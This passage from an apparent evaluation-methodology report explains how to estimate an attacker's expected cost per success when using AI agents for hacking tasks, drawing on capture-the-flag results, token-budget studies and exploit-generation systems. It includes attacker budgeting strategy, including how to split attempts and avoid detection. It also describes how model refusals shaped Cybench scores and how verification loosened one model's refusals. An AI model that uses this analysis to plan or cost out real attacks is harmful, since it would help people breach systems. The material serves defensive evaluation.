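*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for any task that a model either passes or fails. It also defines a frontier, the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a qualified human expert. The frontier is closer to what an attacker would pay, since an attacker can choose the cheapest option for each job. METR groups cost-of-pass with measures of the spending needed to reach a fixed result. Most published success rates instead measure results at a fixed level of spending.

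Besides the cryptography challenge described earlier, Irregular gives figures for a network challenge, in which the agent had to exploit a known flaw and move from one machine to others.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of an attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

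The agent succeeded more than twice as often at the network challenge as at the cryptography challenge, yet a success there cost over four times as much. Irregular attributes part of the difference in cost per attempt to its step limits, which were 1,000 for the network challenge and 100 for the cryptography challenge.

The formula assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. If they can't, it can give a low cost for a useless method. Erol and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, pick answers at random on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best model that was not guessing. The $8.07 includes paying an expert where that was cheaper or the model never found the answer. The random guesses are useless because nobody can tell which are right without already knowing the answers. If an attacker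 has to check whether an attempt succeeded, $c$ has to include the cost of checking.

### Why successful attempts cost less than average

A successful attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, while a failed one often continues until it hits a limit. *CTFusion* (2026) analyses the logs of 3,024 attempts at the capture-the-flag puzzles in NYU CTF Bench. Of these attempts, 158 succeeded. The agent reached the cost limit in 45% of the failures and gave up in 24%. The remaining 30% are marked as suspended in the logs.

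If a successful attempt costs $c_s$ on average and a failed one costs $c_f$, the expected cost per success is

$$E = c_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_f$$

Going by Irregular's figures, a failed attempt at the network challenge cost about $41.60. Each success came with 23 failures on average, so an attacker would pay $7.15 for the successful attempt and about $958 for the failures, or about $965 in total. Using $7.15 as the cost of a success would understate it by a factor of 135. Dividing $7.15 by the success rate gives $172, which is still far too low.

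The large gap between $7.15 and $41.60 also suggests that an attacker might save money by abandoning attempts sooner. AISI advises calculating the cost per success at several spending limits.

### How much an attacker needs to be fairly sure of success

An attacker who has exactly the expected cost to spend may well end up with nothing. In the cryptography challenge, $224 pays for about 59 attempts, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is only 64%. To reach a chance $q$ of success, the attacker needs

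$$n = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts, rounded up.

| Chance of at least one success | Attempts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | $156 |
| 95% | 175 | $667 |
| 99% | 269 | $1,025 |

When $p$ is small, reaching a 95% chance of success costs about three times the expected cost of a success. For the network challenge, that would take 71 attempts, or about $2,850.

Two agents with the same expected cost per success can suit different attackers. An agent that always succeeds at $200 an attempt and one that succeeds 1% of the time at $2 an attempt both cost $200 per success on average. But an attacker with one target and $200 is certain to get in with the first agent and has only a 63% chance with the second. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture this difference, and suggest adding a measure of variance or risk.

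The difference matters much less to a criminal who wants many successes, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. One hundred successes would cost about $22,400 at the cryptography challenge's success rate, and the actual cost would usually be within 20% of that.

### When there are few successes

The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of successes. Irregular doesn't say how many attempts it made at the network challenge, but one success in 24 would fit the reported rate of 4.16%. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 an attempt, the expected cost per success could be from $190 to $38,000. By comparison, 22 successes in 100 attempts give an interval of about 14% to 31%, so the highest plausible cost is only a little over twice the lowest.

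These intervals treat the average cost of an attempt as known. This is usually a minor simplification, because the evaluator observes the cost of every attempt and that cost has an upper limit, while a rare success may occur only once or twice in a whole test.

### When there are none

If every attempt fails, dividing the total cost by the number of successes gives infinity. Erol and colleagues take this to mean that the model cannot do the task. That is correct if the true probability of success is zero, but no number of failures can prove that it is. The evaluator can only calculate how high the probability could be without making the observed failures too unlikely.

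Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit for small trials. The 95% upper bound $p_u$ is the probability at which $n$ failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

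The approximation, known as the rule of three, works well for more than about 30 attempts. For AI attacks, it leads to a simple bound on cost. An evaluator who makes $n$ attempts at a cost of $c$ each has spent $nc$, and the expected cost per success is at least

$$\frac{c}{p_u} \approx \frac{nc}{3}$$

or about a third of what the evaluator spent. With fewer attempts, the exact bound is somewhat higher than a third, so the shortcut errs on the side of caution.

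Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens with one that the evaluator abandons after $2. The rule gives a minimum expected cost of about $3,300 for the first task and $0.67 for the second. The $0.67 bound is almost useless to a defender. The $3,300 bound exceeds an amateur's $1,000 budget on the RAND scale, but a criminal group could easily afford that amount.

Even the $10,000 result doesn't rule out success by the amateur. If the true probability is at the upper bound, someone who spends $1,000 on the same agent has a 26% chance of success. The evaluator would have to spend about $58,000 without a success to bring that upper estimate down to 5%.

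The bound also applies only to the agent and setup that the evaluator tested. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. An evaluator should likewise check whether a broken tool or a safety filter caused the failures.

Long attacks are harder to judge because evaluators often divide them into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails ten times at each of four milestones. From these results, the paper calculates how many tries the agent could make in a real campaign before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence, where a try is one attempt at one milestone. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent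 back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

An intruder who keeps a stolen password after a later step fails is closer to the ten-try case. Both calculations also assume that the agent would do no better at each milestone in a real attack than it did from the prepared states. The test cannot confirm this assumption.

### When attempts fail for the same reason

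The formula $c/p$ can be badly wrong if one failure makes the next more likely. This happens when an agent retries with its failed attempt still in its context, the text it reads before each action. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an attempt as a series of steps that must all go right, with a higher error rate per step after a failure. If the first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$ and each later one with a lower probability $p_1$, the expected cost becomes

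$$E = c\left(1 + \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the error rate per step rises from 5% to 10% after the first failed attempt. The first attempt then succeeds 36% of the time, and later ones only 12%. A success takes 6.3 attempts on average, compared with 2.8 if the error rate had stayed at 5%. Later attempts also cost more, because the agent rereads the history of earlier ones at every step. An attacker can easily avoid both problems by clearing the context before each retry.

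Clearing the context doesn't help if the cause of the failure lies in the task. *CWE-bench* (2026), which measures how well agents repair security flaws, a defensive task, reports that GPT-6 Astra made four attempts at each of 250 tasks. It passed all four on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44, so it failed all four on the other 68. Retrying could help only with the 44 tasks with mixed results.

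Switching to another agent can help more than retrying with the same one. Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least one attempt on 33 of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together passed 226 of the 250 tasks, while the best single agent of the three passed 198. If the same is true of attack tasks, an attacker who has failed several times with one model would have reason to try another, and a cost estimate based on a single model will be too high for the tasks that only other models can do.

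*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary programming. The researchers ran 16 models on 99 problems, five times each with the same prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. An evaluator who treats one model's 495 runs as independent gets a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. Unlimited repetition could have narrowed the correct interval by at most 23%, so spending on more tasks is usually a better way to gain precision. The researchers' settings made the models' output less random than is common in such tests, and repetition might help more with other settings.

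### When the average covers different tasks

Pooling tasks of unequal difficulty can produce a cost that applies to none of them. Suppose an agent attacks each of ten servers ten times, at $1 an attempt. It succeeds every time on two servers and never on the other eight. The pooled success rate is 20%, so the expected cost is $5 per success.

The expected cost of a success is $5 for a criminal who tries each of a thousand similar servers once. An attacker who wants one particular server will pay $1 if it is vulnerable, and could otherwise spend any amount without getting in.

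Pooling is misleading even if every task is solvable. If each attempt costs $1 and the success rates on two tasks are 50% and 1%, the pooled rate is 25.5% and the pooled cost is $3.92 per success. But someone who keeps trying until each task is solved would expect to pay $2 for the first and $100 for the second, an average of $51. Erol and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the cost separately for each problem before averaging.

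The hardest tasks can dominate such an average. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and at 159 prompts meant to make models produce harmful content. For any one task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as attempts increase. The average of this chance over all tasks can fall much more slowly, because a few tasks have extremely low success rates.

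If tasks' success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, about 9% of tasks would still be unsolved after ten attempts each, compared with about 0.1% if every task had a 50% success rate. With evenly spread rates, the average expected cost would be infinite because tasks with success rates close to zero cost so much. Reporting the median cost or the share of tasks that cost less than a stated sum is more useful in such cases.

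### The Cybench results

The Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues show how the choice of denominator and a model's refusals can change the calculated cost of a success. Each model made three attempts at each of the 39 puzzles, 117 in all. In each attempt, the agent could run commands and Python programs and submit up to three answers. An attempt that exceeded its spending cap, which was $2.10 for most models, counted as a failure. The agents had no information about the cap.

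| Model | Cap | Success rate | Refused attempts | Total cost | Published cost per solve | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $42.47 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $48.88 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 | $40.66 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $94.58 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
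| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $30.43 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 | $36.63 | $1.43 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $1.55 | $0.42 | $0.14 |

The last column does not come from the study. Kassianik and colleagues divide the total cost by the average number of puzzles solved per round, out of 39, but the total appears to cover all three rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $94.58, and one round of 39 attempts, capped at $2.10 each, could have cost at most about $82. The published costs per solve are therefore about three times the expected cost per success as defined here. The ranking of the models is the same either way, but the published figures cannot be compared directly with Irregular's.

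To calculate confidence intervals, Kassianik and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of puzzles. They kept the three attempts at each puzzle together because attempts at the same puzzle tend to have the same result. The interval for the success rate was 87% to 99% for GPT-5.5 and 77% to 95% for DeepSeek v4 Flash at the $2.10 cap.

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success in the table, but it is also the least useful model because it refused 90.6% of its attempts. A refusal ends an attempt almost immediately, so it lowers the success rate but adds very little to the total cost. Claude Fable 5's 117 refusals cost $1.64 in total, about 1.4 cents each. Kassianik and colleagues call DeepSeek v4 Flash, not GPT-5.6 Sol, the most cost-efficient model.

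GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 11 attempts that it didn't refuse. Those successes cover at most 11 of the 39 puzzles, which may be easier than the rest or may simply look more harmless. An attacker who needed a solution to one of the other puzzles could not rely on getting it for $0.42, because the safety filter will probably block a task that it has blocked before.

The refusal counts also affect how some higher scores should be interpreted. The study classifies all seven of GPT-5.5's failures as refusals. GPT-5.6 Terra failed 40 times, 39 of them through refusals, so its score of 65.8% mostly reflects how often it refused. These counts may be slightly too high, because the method for detecting refusals also looks for statements of inability, which an agent might make when it is stuck.

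Refusals can also depend on who is asking. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87.2% of the puzzles. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed between the two runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% over the same period. They give no cost for the later runs, so the $0.42 is a poor guide to what a verified customer would pay for a success with GPT-5.6 Sol.

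## Setting how much the agent may spend

An agent can fail because a task is too hard for it or because it reaches a limit before it can finish. Evaluators set these limits in dollars, tokens, hours or turns. A success rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure, so it means little unless the limit is also reported.

A capability curve gives the fuller result by plotting the success rate against the budget allowed. An evaluator does not have to repeat the test at every budget to draw one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave every attempt a generous limit and recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. If attempt $i$ succeeds after $\kappa_i$ tokens, the success rate at any smaller budget $b$ is the share of the $N$ attempts that had succeeded by then:

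$$F(b) = \frac{\text{number of attempts with } \kappa_i \le b}{N}$$

This shortcut assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. METR points out that someone who expects to work for a day may choose a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a week. If agents plan around their budget too, the left side of the curve will be somewhat wrong.

If an agent's score is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a minimum estimate of what the agent can do. Readers often can't check this. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 published sources for the benchmarks they studied, and 42 of them gave no token limit.

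### What larger budgets revealed

Low limits used to do little harm, because older models soon lost track of what they were doing and extra tokens rarely helped. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published evidence that this had changed (AISI, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). Each organisation tested models released in November 2025, along with older ones, on some of its private attack tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed, while the older ones gained less.

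Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget per attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That would be a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would require a budget of 100 million tokens.

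These attempts were still cheap. AISI's cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per attempt ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few. An amateur with $1,000 could therefore pay for about a hundred attempts at AISI's average cost. Evaluators spend more because they repeat each task. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 for every model tested. AISI cautions that it made too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software that runs them.

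McFadyen and colleagues extended the work to seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. On a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, the success rates of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. Their test for "still rising" compares the score at the limit with the score at half the limit, and asks whether the difference amounts to at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens:

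$$g = \frac{F(b_{\max}) - F(b_{\max}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

This test is very sensitive, because only two successes in the second half of the budget, across five attempts at each of 71 tasks, are enough to pass it. The result shows that the models had not reached their limit at 50 million tokens, but it doesn't show that a larger budget would have helped much.

### Why the cost per success falls and then rises

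A higher spending limit lets more attempts succeed, but it also makes each failure more expensive. The table shows an invented example of 100 attempts at one task. Each failed attempt spends the full limit, and each successful one spends exactly one of the amounts listed as limits.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
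| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100.00 | $100 |
| $2 | 10 | $199 | $19.90 | $11 |
| $4 | 20 | $379 | $18.95 | $18 |
| $8 | 26 | $699 | $26.88 | $53 |
| $16 | 29 | $1,291 | $44.52 | $197 |
| $32 | 31 | $2,427 | $78.29 | $568 |

With a $1 limit, the attacker pays for a hundred attempts, and almost none of them finish. Raising the limit lowers the cost per success as long as each extra success costs less than the current average. Beyond $4, each extra success costs more than that average, so the cost per success rises, because most of the attempts still running have made a fatal mistake or followed a useless lead. AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success fell and then rose on their difficult challenges.

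An evaluator who sets a limit of $32 per attempt to find out what the agent can do, and then divides the total cost by the number of successes, would report a cost of $78 per success, when an attacker could get one for $19. The long attempts are still useful, because the evaluator can use their records to calculate the cost per success under any lower limit.

### One long attempt or many short ones

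The same money can buy one long attempt or several short ones. If an attacker divides a budget $B$ equally among $k$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - F(B/k)\bigr)^k$$

With $32 to spend on the task in the table, one long attempt has a 31% chance of success. Four attempts at $8 raise the chance to 70%, and eight at $4 raise it to 83%, but 32 attempts at $1 lower it to 28%. If the agent never finishes a harder task for less than $20 and finishes it half the time for $32, one long attempt has a 50% chance, and dividing the money evenly between several attempts reduces that to zero.

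Real attack tasks often resemble the harder one. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful attempts at a given task need fairly similar numbers of tokens. A benchmark's success rate can still rise smoothly with the token budget, because its tasks need very different amounts. An attempt that stops well short of what its task needs will almost always fail, however often the attacker repeats it. For instance, no model AISI tested could finish one of its simulated networks with less than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed.

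McFadyen and colleagues measured the trade-off on the benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The closest to hacking is TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. One attempt with 10 million tokens solved 65.7% of the tasks on average, and ten attempts with a million tokens each solved 72.0%. Splitting the budget across ten attempts improved the score only when the total reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that need no tools, splitting helped from about 219,000 tokens, and at 5 million it raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%. The newer models generally gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts than with one long one.

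The best choice can also lie between one long session and many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave the model Kimi K2.7 a shape-packing puzzle and a total of 100 million tokens. They measured how quickly a single session improved and found a turning point at 38 million tokens, after which a fresh start would gain more than continuing. That suggested splitting the budget into three sessions. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. However, the puzzle rewards gradual improvement, while an attack usually either works or doesn't, and the turning point was different even for the puzzle's own benchmark as a whole. An evaluator can use the same method but should measure the turning point for each kind of task.

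Attackers who fear detection have another reason to prefer one long attempt. Each restart probably repeats some of the scanning and guessing that could set off an alarm.

### Time horizons depend on the budget

Budgets also affect claims about how fast AI is improving. Progress is commonly tracked by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated this with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which it knew was low. A fixed limit makes models comparable over time, and without this one the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that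 would take a skilled person eight hours or more, on every attempt.

The limit matters because longer tasks need more tokens. In July, AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed, for 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship was a power law:

$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

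A task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary widely. AISI also gives rounded examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These figures rise faster than this trend, so they are too rough for calculating a budget.

A fixed limit thus cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best current models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The power law implies that the horizon would have grown by a factor of at least 20 if agents failed only because they ran out of tokens. It grew sevenfold, so agents evidently fail at long tasks for other reasons too. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours, so AISI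 had to extrapolate.

Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so progress looks faster when the budget is larger. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference that large would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7 months comes from a different set of models, but it shows why a doubling time should always be quoted with its token limit.

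Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons that spending on tokens may rise. Models may be completing longer tasks, which would also have cost more with human workers, or they may be spending more relative to the human cost of the same task. A higher token bill therefore does not by itself mean that AI is becoming worse value. A fixed token limit becomes tighter relative to the human cost as tasks get longer, so a limit set as a share of an expert's wage would be more realistic for an attacker choosing between an agent and a hired expert.

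### Which measure answers which question

An evaluator can reduce a capability curve to one number in several ways, which METR's July 2026 note classifies. The table lists the ones most useful for measuring attacks.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | Success rate at a chosen budget | What can an attacker with this much money do? |
| Spending at fixed score | Smallest budget that reaches a chosen success rate | How much money does this attack require? |
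| Human-relative cost | A person's cost of reaching a score, divided by the agent's | How much cheaper is the agent than a person? |
| Score at practical plateau | Success rate where the curve has nearly flattened | What can the agent do if money hardly matters? |
| Expenditure horizon | Largest budget at which the agent still matches a person with the same budget | When is it better to hire people? |

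The invented example of 100 attempts shows the difference between the first two. With a fixed limit of $4 per attempt, the agent succeeds 20% of the time. To reach a fixed score of 30%, it needs a limit of $32, because at $16 it succeeds only 29% of the time. If the model never reaches the fixed score, the spending needed to reach it has no finite value.

Human-relative cost depends heavily on the wage the evaluator assumes. If an expert needs eight hours for a task and an agent does it equally reliably for $10, the agent is 12 times cheaper than an expert paid $15 an hour and 80 times cheaper than one paid $100. METR notes that this measure still works when agents outperform people at every budget, while the expenditure horizon has no finite value in that case. METR also advises counting all costs for both the agent and the human, not only tokens and wages.

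### Where more spending does not help

On some tests, scores soon stop improving much as the token limit rises. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tried stopped improving within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens, and raising it to 10 million added about 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens also added 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. Within cybersecurity, Kassianik and colleagues found that investigating past intrusions benefits less from a larger budget than attacking does. Investigation depends more on using tools carefully and choosing which records to look up.

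In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the two oldest models stopped improving sooner than most later ones as the budget grew on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a plateau for models from every release period it covers, but also that the largest useful budget has grown over time. If a model or task has a demonstrated plateau, raising the spending limit beyond that point only adds cost.

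A flat curve can also result from the test's own rules. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Between 92% and 100% of attempts on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro ended this way when agents got no feedback on their answers. Most of the extra budget was therefore never spent, and a different set-up might have used it.

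### Choosing a limit and defending it

The evaluator should start with how much money the attacker has and convert it into tokens, since the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts on different models. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token test with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could buy about 7 billion DeepSeek V4-Pro tokens, so a shared limit of 100 million tokens would compare the models fairly by compute but not by price.

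The next step is a pilot with a few long attempts at each task, allowing more tokens for tasks that take people longer. Short attempts can replace some of the long ones. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at a million tokens, while the full evaluation used five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks may be the most important for a safety evaluation.

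The pilot shows whether the curve has flattened. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it defines by whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. If the curve is still rising, the evaluator can raise the limit or publish the score as a minimum. Keeping the limit is easy to defend when it already equals all the money the chosen attacker has. Otherwise the evaluator should report how many successes came in the second half of the budget, which readers can judge more easily than the word "plateau".

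To measure the cost per success, the evaluator picks the spending limit that gave the lowest cost per success in the pilot, then measures that cost again with fresh attempts. Reusing the pilot attempts would slightly understate the cost, because the lowest result in a small sample is often partly due to chance. Each new model needs its own pilot. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that successful attempts with GPT-6 Astra cost substantially less than with GPT-5.6 Sol at the same token prices, so a limit chosen for the older model could overstate the newer one's costs.

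Ending attempts that look hopeless saves money, but it can also end some that would have succeeded. *BAGEN* (2026) stopped an attempt whenever the model predicted that it could not finish within its budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That is a good trade for an agent that succeeds half the time, but a loss of that size could remove nearly every success if the agent succeeds in only 2% of attempts. The evaluator should therefore first record the predictions without stopping any attempts.

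A safer way to save is to stop making attempts once the answer is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, that stops repeating a task or group of tasks when the estimated score is precise enough or more attempts no longer change its uncertainty. The tool does not shorten individual attempts, so the evaluator still has to set the spending limit first. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop requires more data before it stops, because one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

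Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned attempts in an evaluation with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, and led to the same overall conclusions. Those tests used public benchmarks such as mathematics problems and writing exercises. The reduction would probably be smaller for attack tasks that an evaluator had planned to repeat only five times. AISI suggests first applying the tool to a finished evaluation, then running it during a live one only to report what it would have stopped, and only then allowing it to stop attempts.

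## Measuring the cost of finding and exploiting software flaws

The expected cost per success depends on what counts as a success. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, success means finding the flag. An agent that searches real software produces several kinds of result before anyone has a usable attack, and different published prices refer to different kinds.

### Four units

An evaluator can divide the cost of a search by the number of programs scanned, suspected flaws, confirmed flaws or working exploits. A suspected flaw is a report that nobody has checked. It becomes a confirmed flaw when a test or a person shows that it is real.

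Suppose an agent scans 500 programs at $2 each and reports 250 suspected flaws. Automatic tests cost $1 per report and confirm 50 of the flaws. The agent then tries to write an exploit for each confirmed flaw and succeeds for 10 of them. Each attempt costs $10.

| Unit | Number | Total spent so far | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program scanned | 500 | $1,000 | $2 |
| Suspected flaw | 250 | $1,000 | $4 |
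| Confirmed flaw | 50 | $1,250 | $25 |
| Working exploit | 10 | $1,750 | $175 |

All four prices are correct, although the highest is nearly 90 times the lowest. An attacker who starts with 50 known flaws would pay only for the exploit attempts, which comes to $50 per exploit. The research group Epoch AI treats finding flaws and developing exploits as separate capabilities, and the price of one is of little use for estimating the price of the other.

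Even within one experiment, the average cost depends on what is being counted. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports an average cost of $0.089 per JavaScript package. The average was $0.084 for the packages that the agent managed to exploit, which excludes the failures. Dividing the total cost by the number of valid exploits gives $0.050, because the agent often wrote several exploits for one package. It averaged about 1.8 exploits per package tested, far more than anyone should expect from randomly chosen packages. The extra exploits also add little for an attacker who needs only one way into a program.

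### An early estimate for known flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws, giving it the public description of each. The agent made five attempts at each flaw. It exploited 13 of them at least once, and 40% of all attempts succeeded. An attempt cost $3.52 on average, nearly all of it for input tokens. Including failed attempts, the average cost per successful exploit was $8.80.

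They compared this with an estimated $25 for a human expert, based on half an hour of work at $50 an hour, but they didn't time anyone on these flaws. They also judged by hand whether each attempt had succeeded, and the $8.80 per exploit leaves out that work. Ten minutes of checking per attempt, at the same $50 an hour, would raise the cost of an exploit to about $30, which is more than the estimate for the human expert.

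Without the descriptions, the agent exploited only one of the 15 flaws. It took about as many actions as before, so 75 attempts would again have cost roughly $264. Depending on how many of the five attempts at that flaw succeeded, an exploit cost between $53 and $264, or 6 to 30 times as much as with the description. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiment still shows why the costs of exploiting known flaws and zero-days need to be kept separate.

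### New flaws in lightly tested code

WordPress, a program for running websites, has more than a million plugins, many with only one volunteer maintaining them. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes a system that researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security built in three days to search these plugins. An AI model reads the code and reports suspected flaws, then the system sets up a test site and tries to exploit each flaw through a browser. In 72 hours it found more than 300 critical zero-days, all of which the researchers confirmed by hand. Steven Yu of TrendAI put the average cost at about $20 per flaw.

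That price is hard to reconcile with the token count. Three hundred flaws at $20 each come to $6,000, but the system logged only about 222 million tokens, which implies $27 per million. MAPTA, the web-attack agent described earlier, used a model that cost $10 per million output tokens and much less for input. The log may omit cached tokens or part of the campaign, or the researchers may have used an expensive model. The article does not name the model or its prices, so readers cannot check these explanations.

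The $20 figure is an average over the plugins that turned out to be weak. Yu warned that it does not mean anyone can find a flaw in any WordPress site for that price, because the cost depends heavily on how secure the code is. An attacker who needs a flaw in one particular plugin could pay far more, or find nothing.

*A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes VulnSage, a system used to search 140,413 JavaScript and Java packages. Conventional code analysis first raised 2,413 alerts about places where outside data might reach a dangerous operation. For each alert, AI agents wrote an exploit, ran it in a sandbox and used the error messages to improve it, with at most 20 tries. They produced 672 programs that reached the dangerous operation. Of these, 183 exploited a real flaw, and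 146 of those flaws were new.

Chen and colleagues conclude that VulnSage takes 8 minutes and costs $0.97 "per vulnerability". Their table shows that these are averages per alert, whether or not the alert led to a working exploit. At $0.97 each, 2,413 alerts would cost about $2,340, or less than two cents per package, $12.79 per working exploit and $16.03 per exploit of a new flaw. The true total was probably somewhat lower, because the cases used to calculate the average included a larger share of Java code, which cost more.

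The success rate is less certain than the cost. Chen and colleagues also examined a random sample of 60 alerts and found that VulnSage had working exploits for 13 of them, or 22%, compared with 8% for the whole set. They do not explain the difference. At the 22% rate, each working exploit would cost about $4.50.

VulnSage costs about $16 per new flaw, and the WordPress system costs about $20. Comparing their headline prices of $0.97 and $20 makes VulnSage look about 20 times cheaper.

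### New flaws in heavily tested code

FFmpeg, a video-processing library, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. depthfirst's *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* reports that the company's agent found 21 previously unknown flaws in it, after Google and Anthropic had searched the code intensively. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000*, depthfirst put the cost at roughly $1,000 in compute, or about $48 per flaw. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and it excludes staff time and the cost of building the agent.

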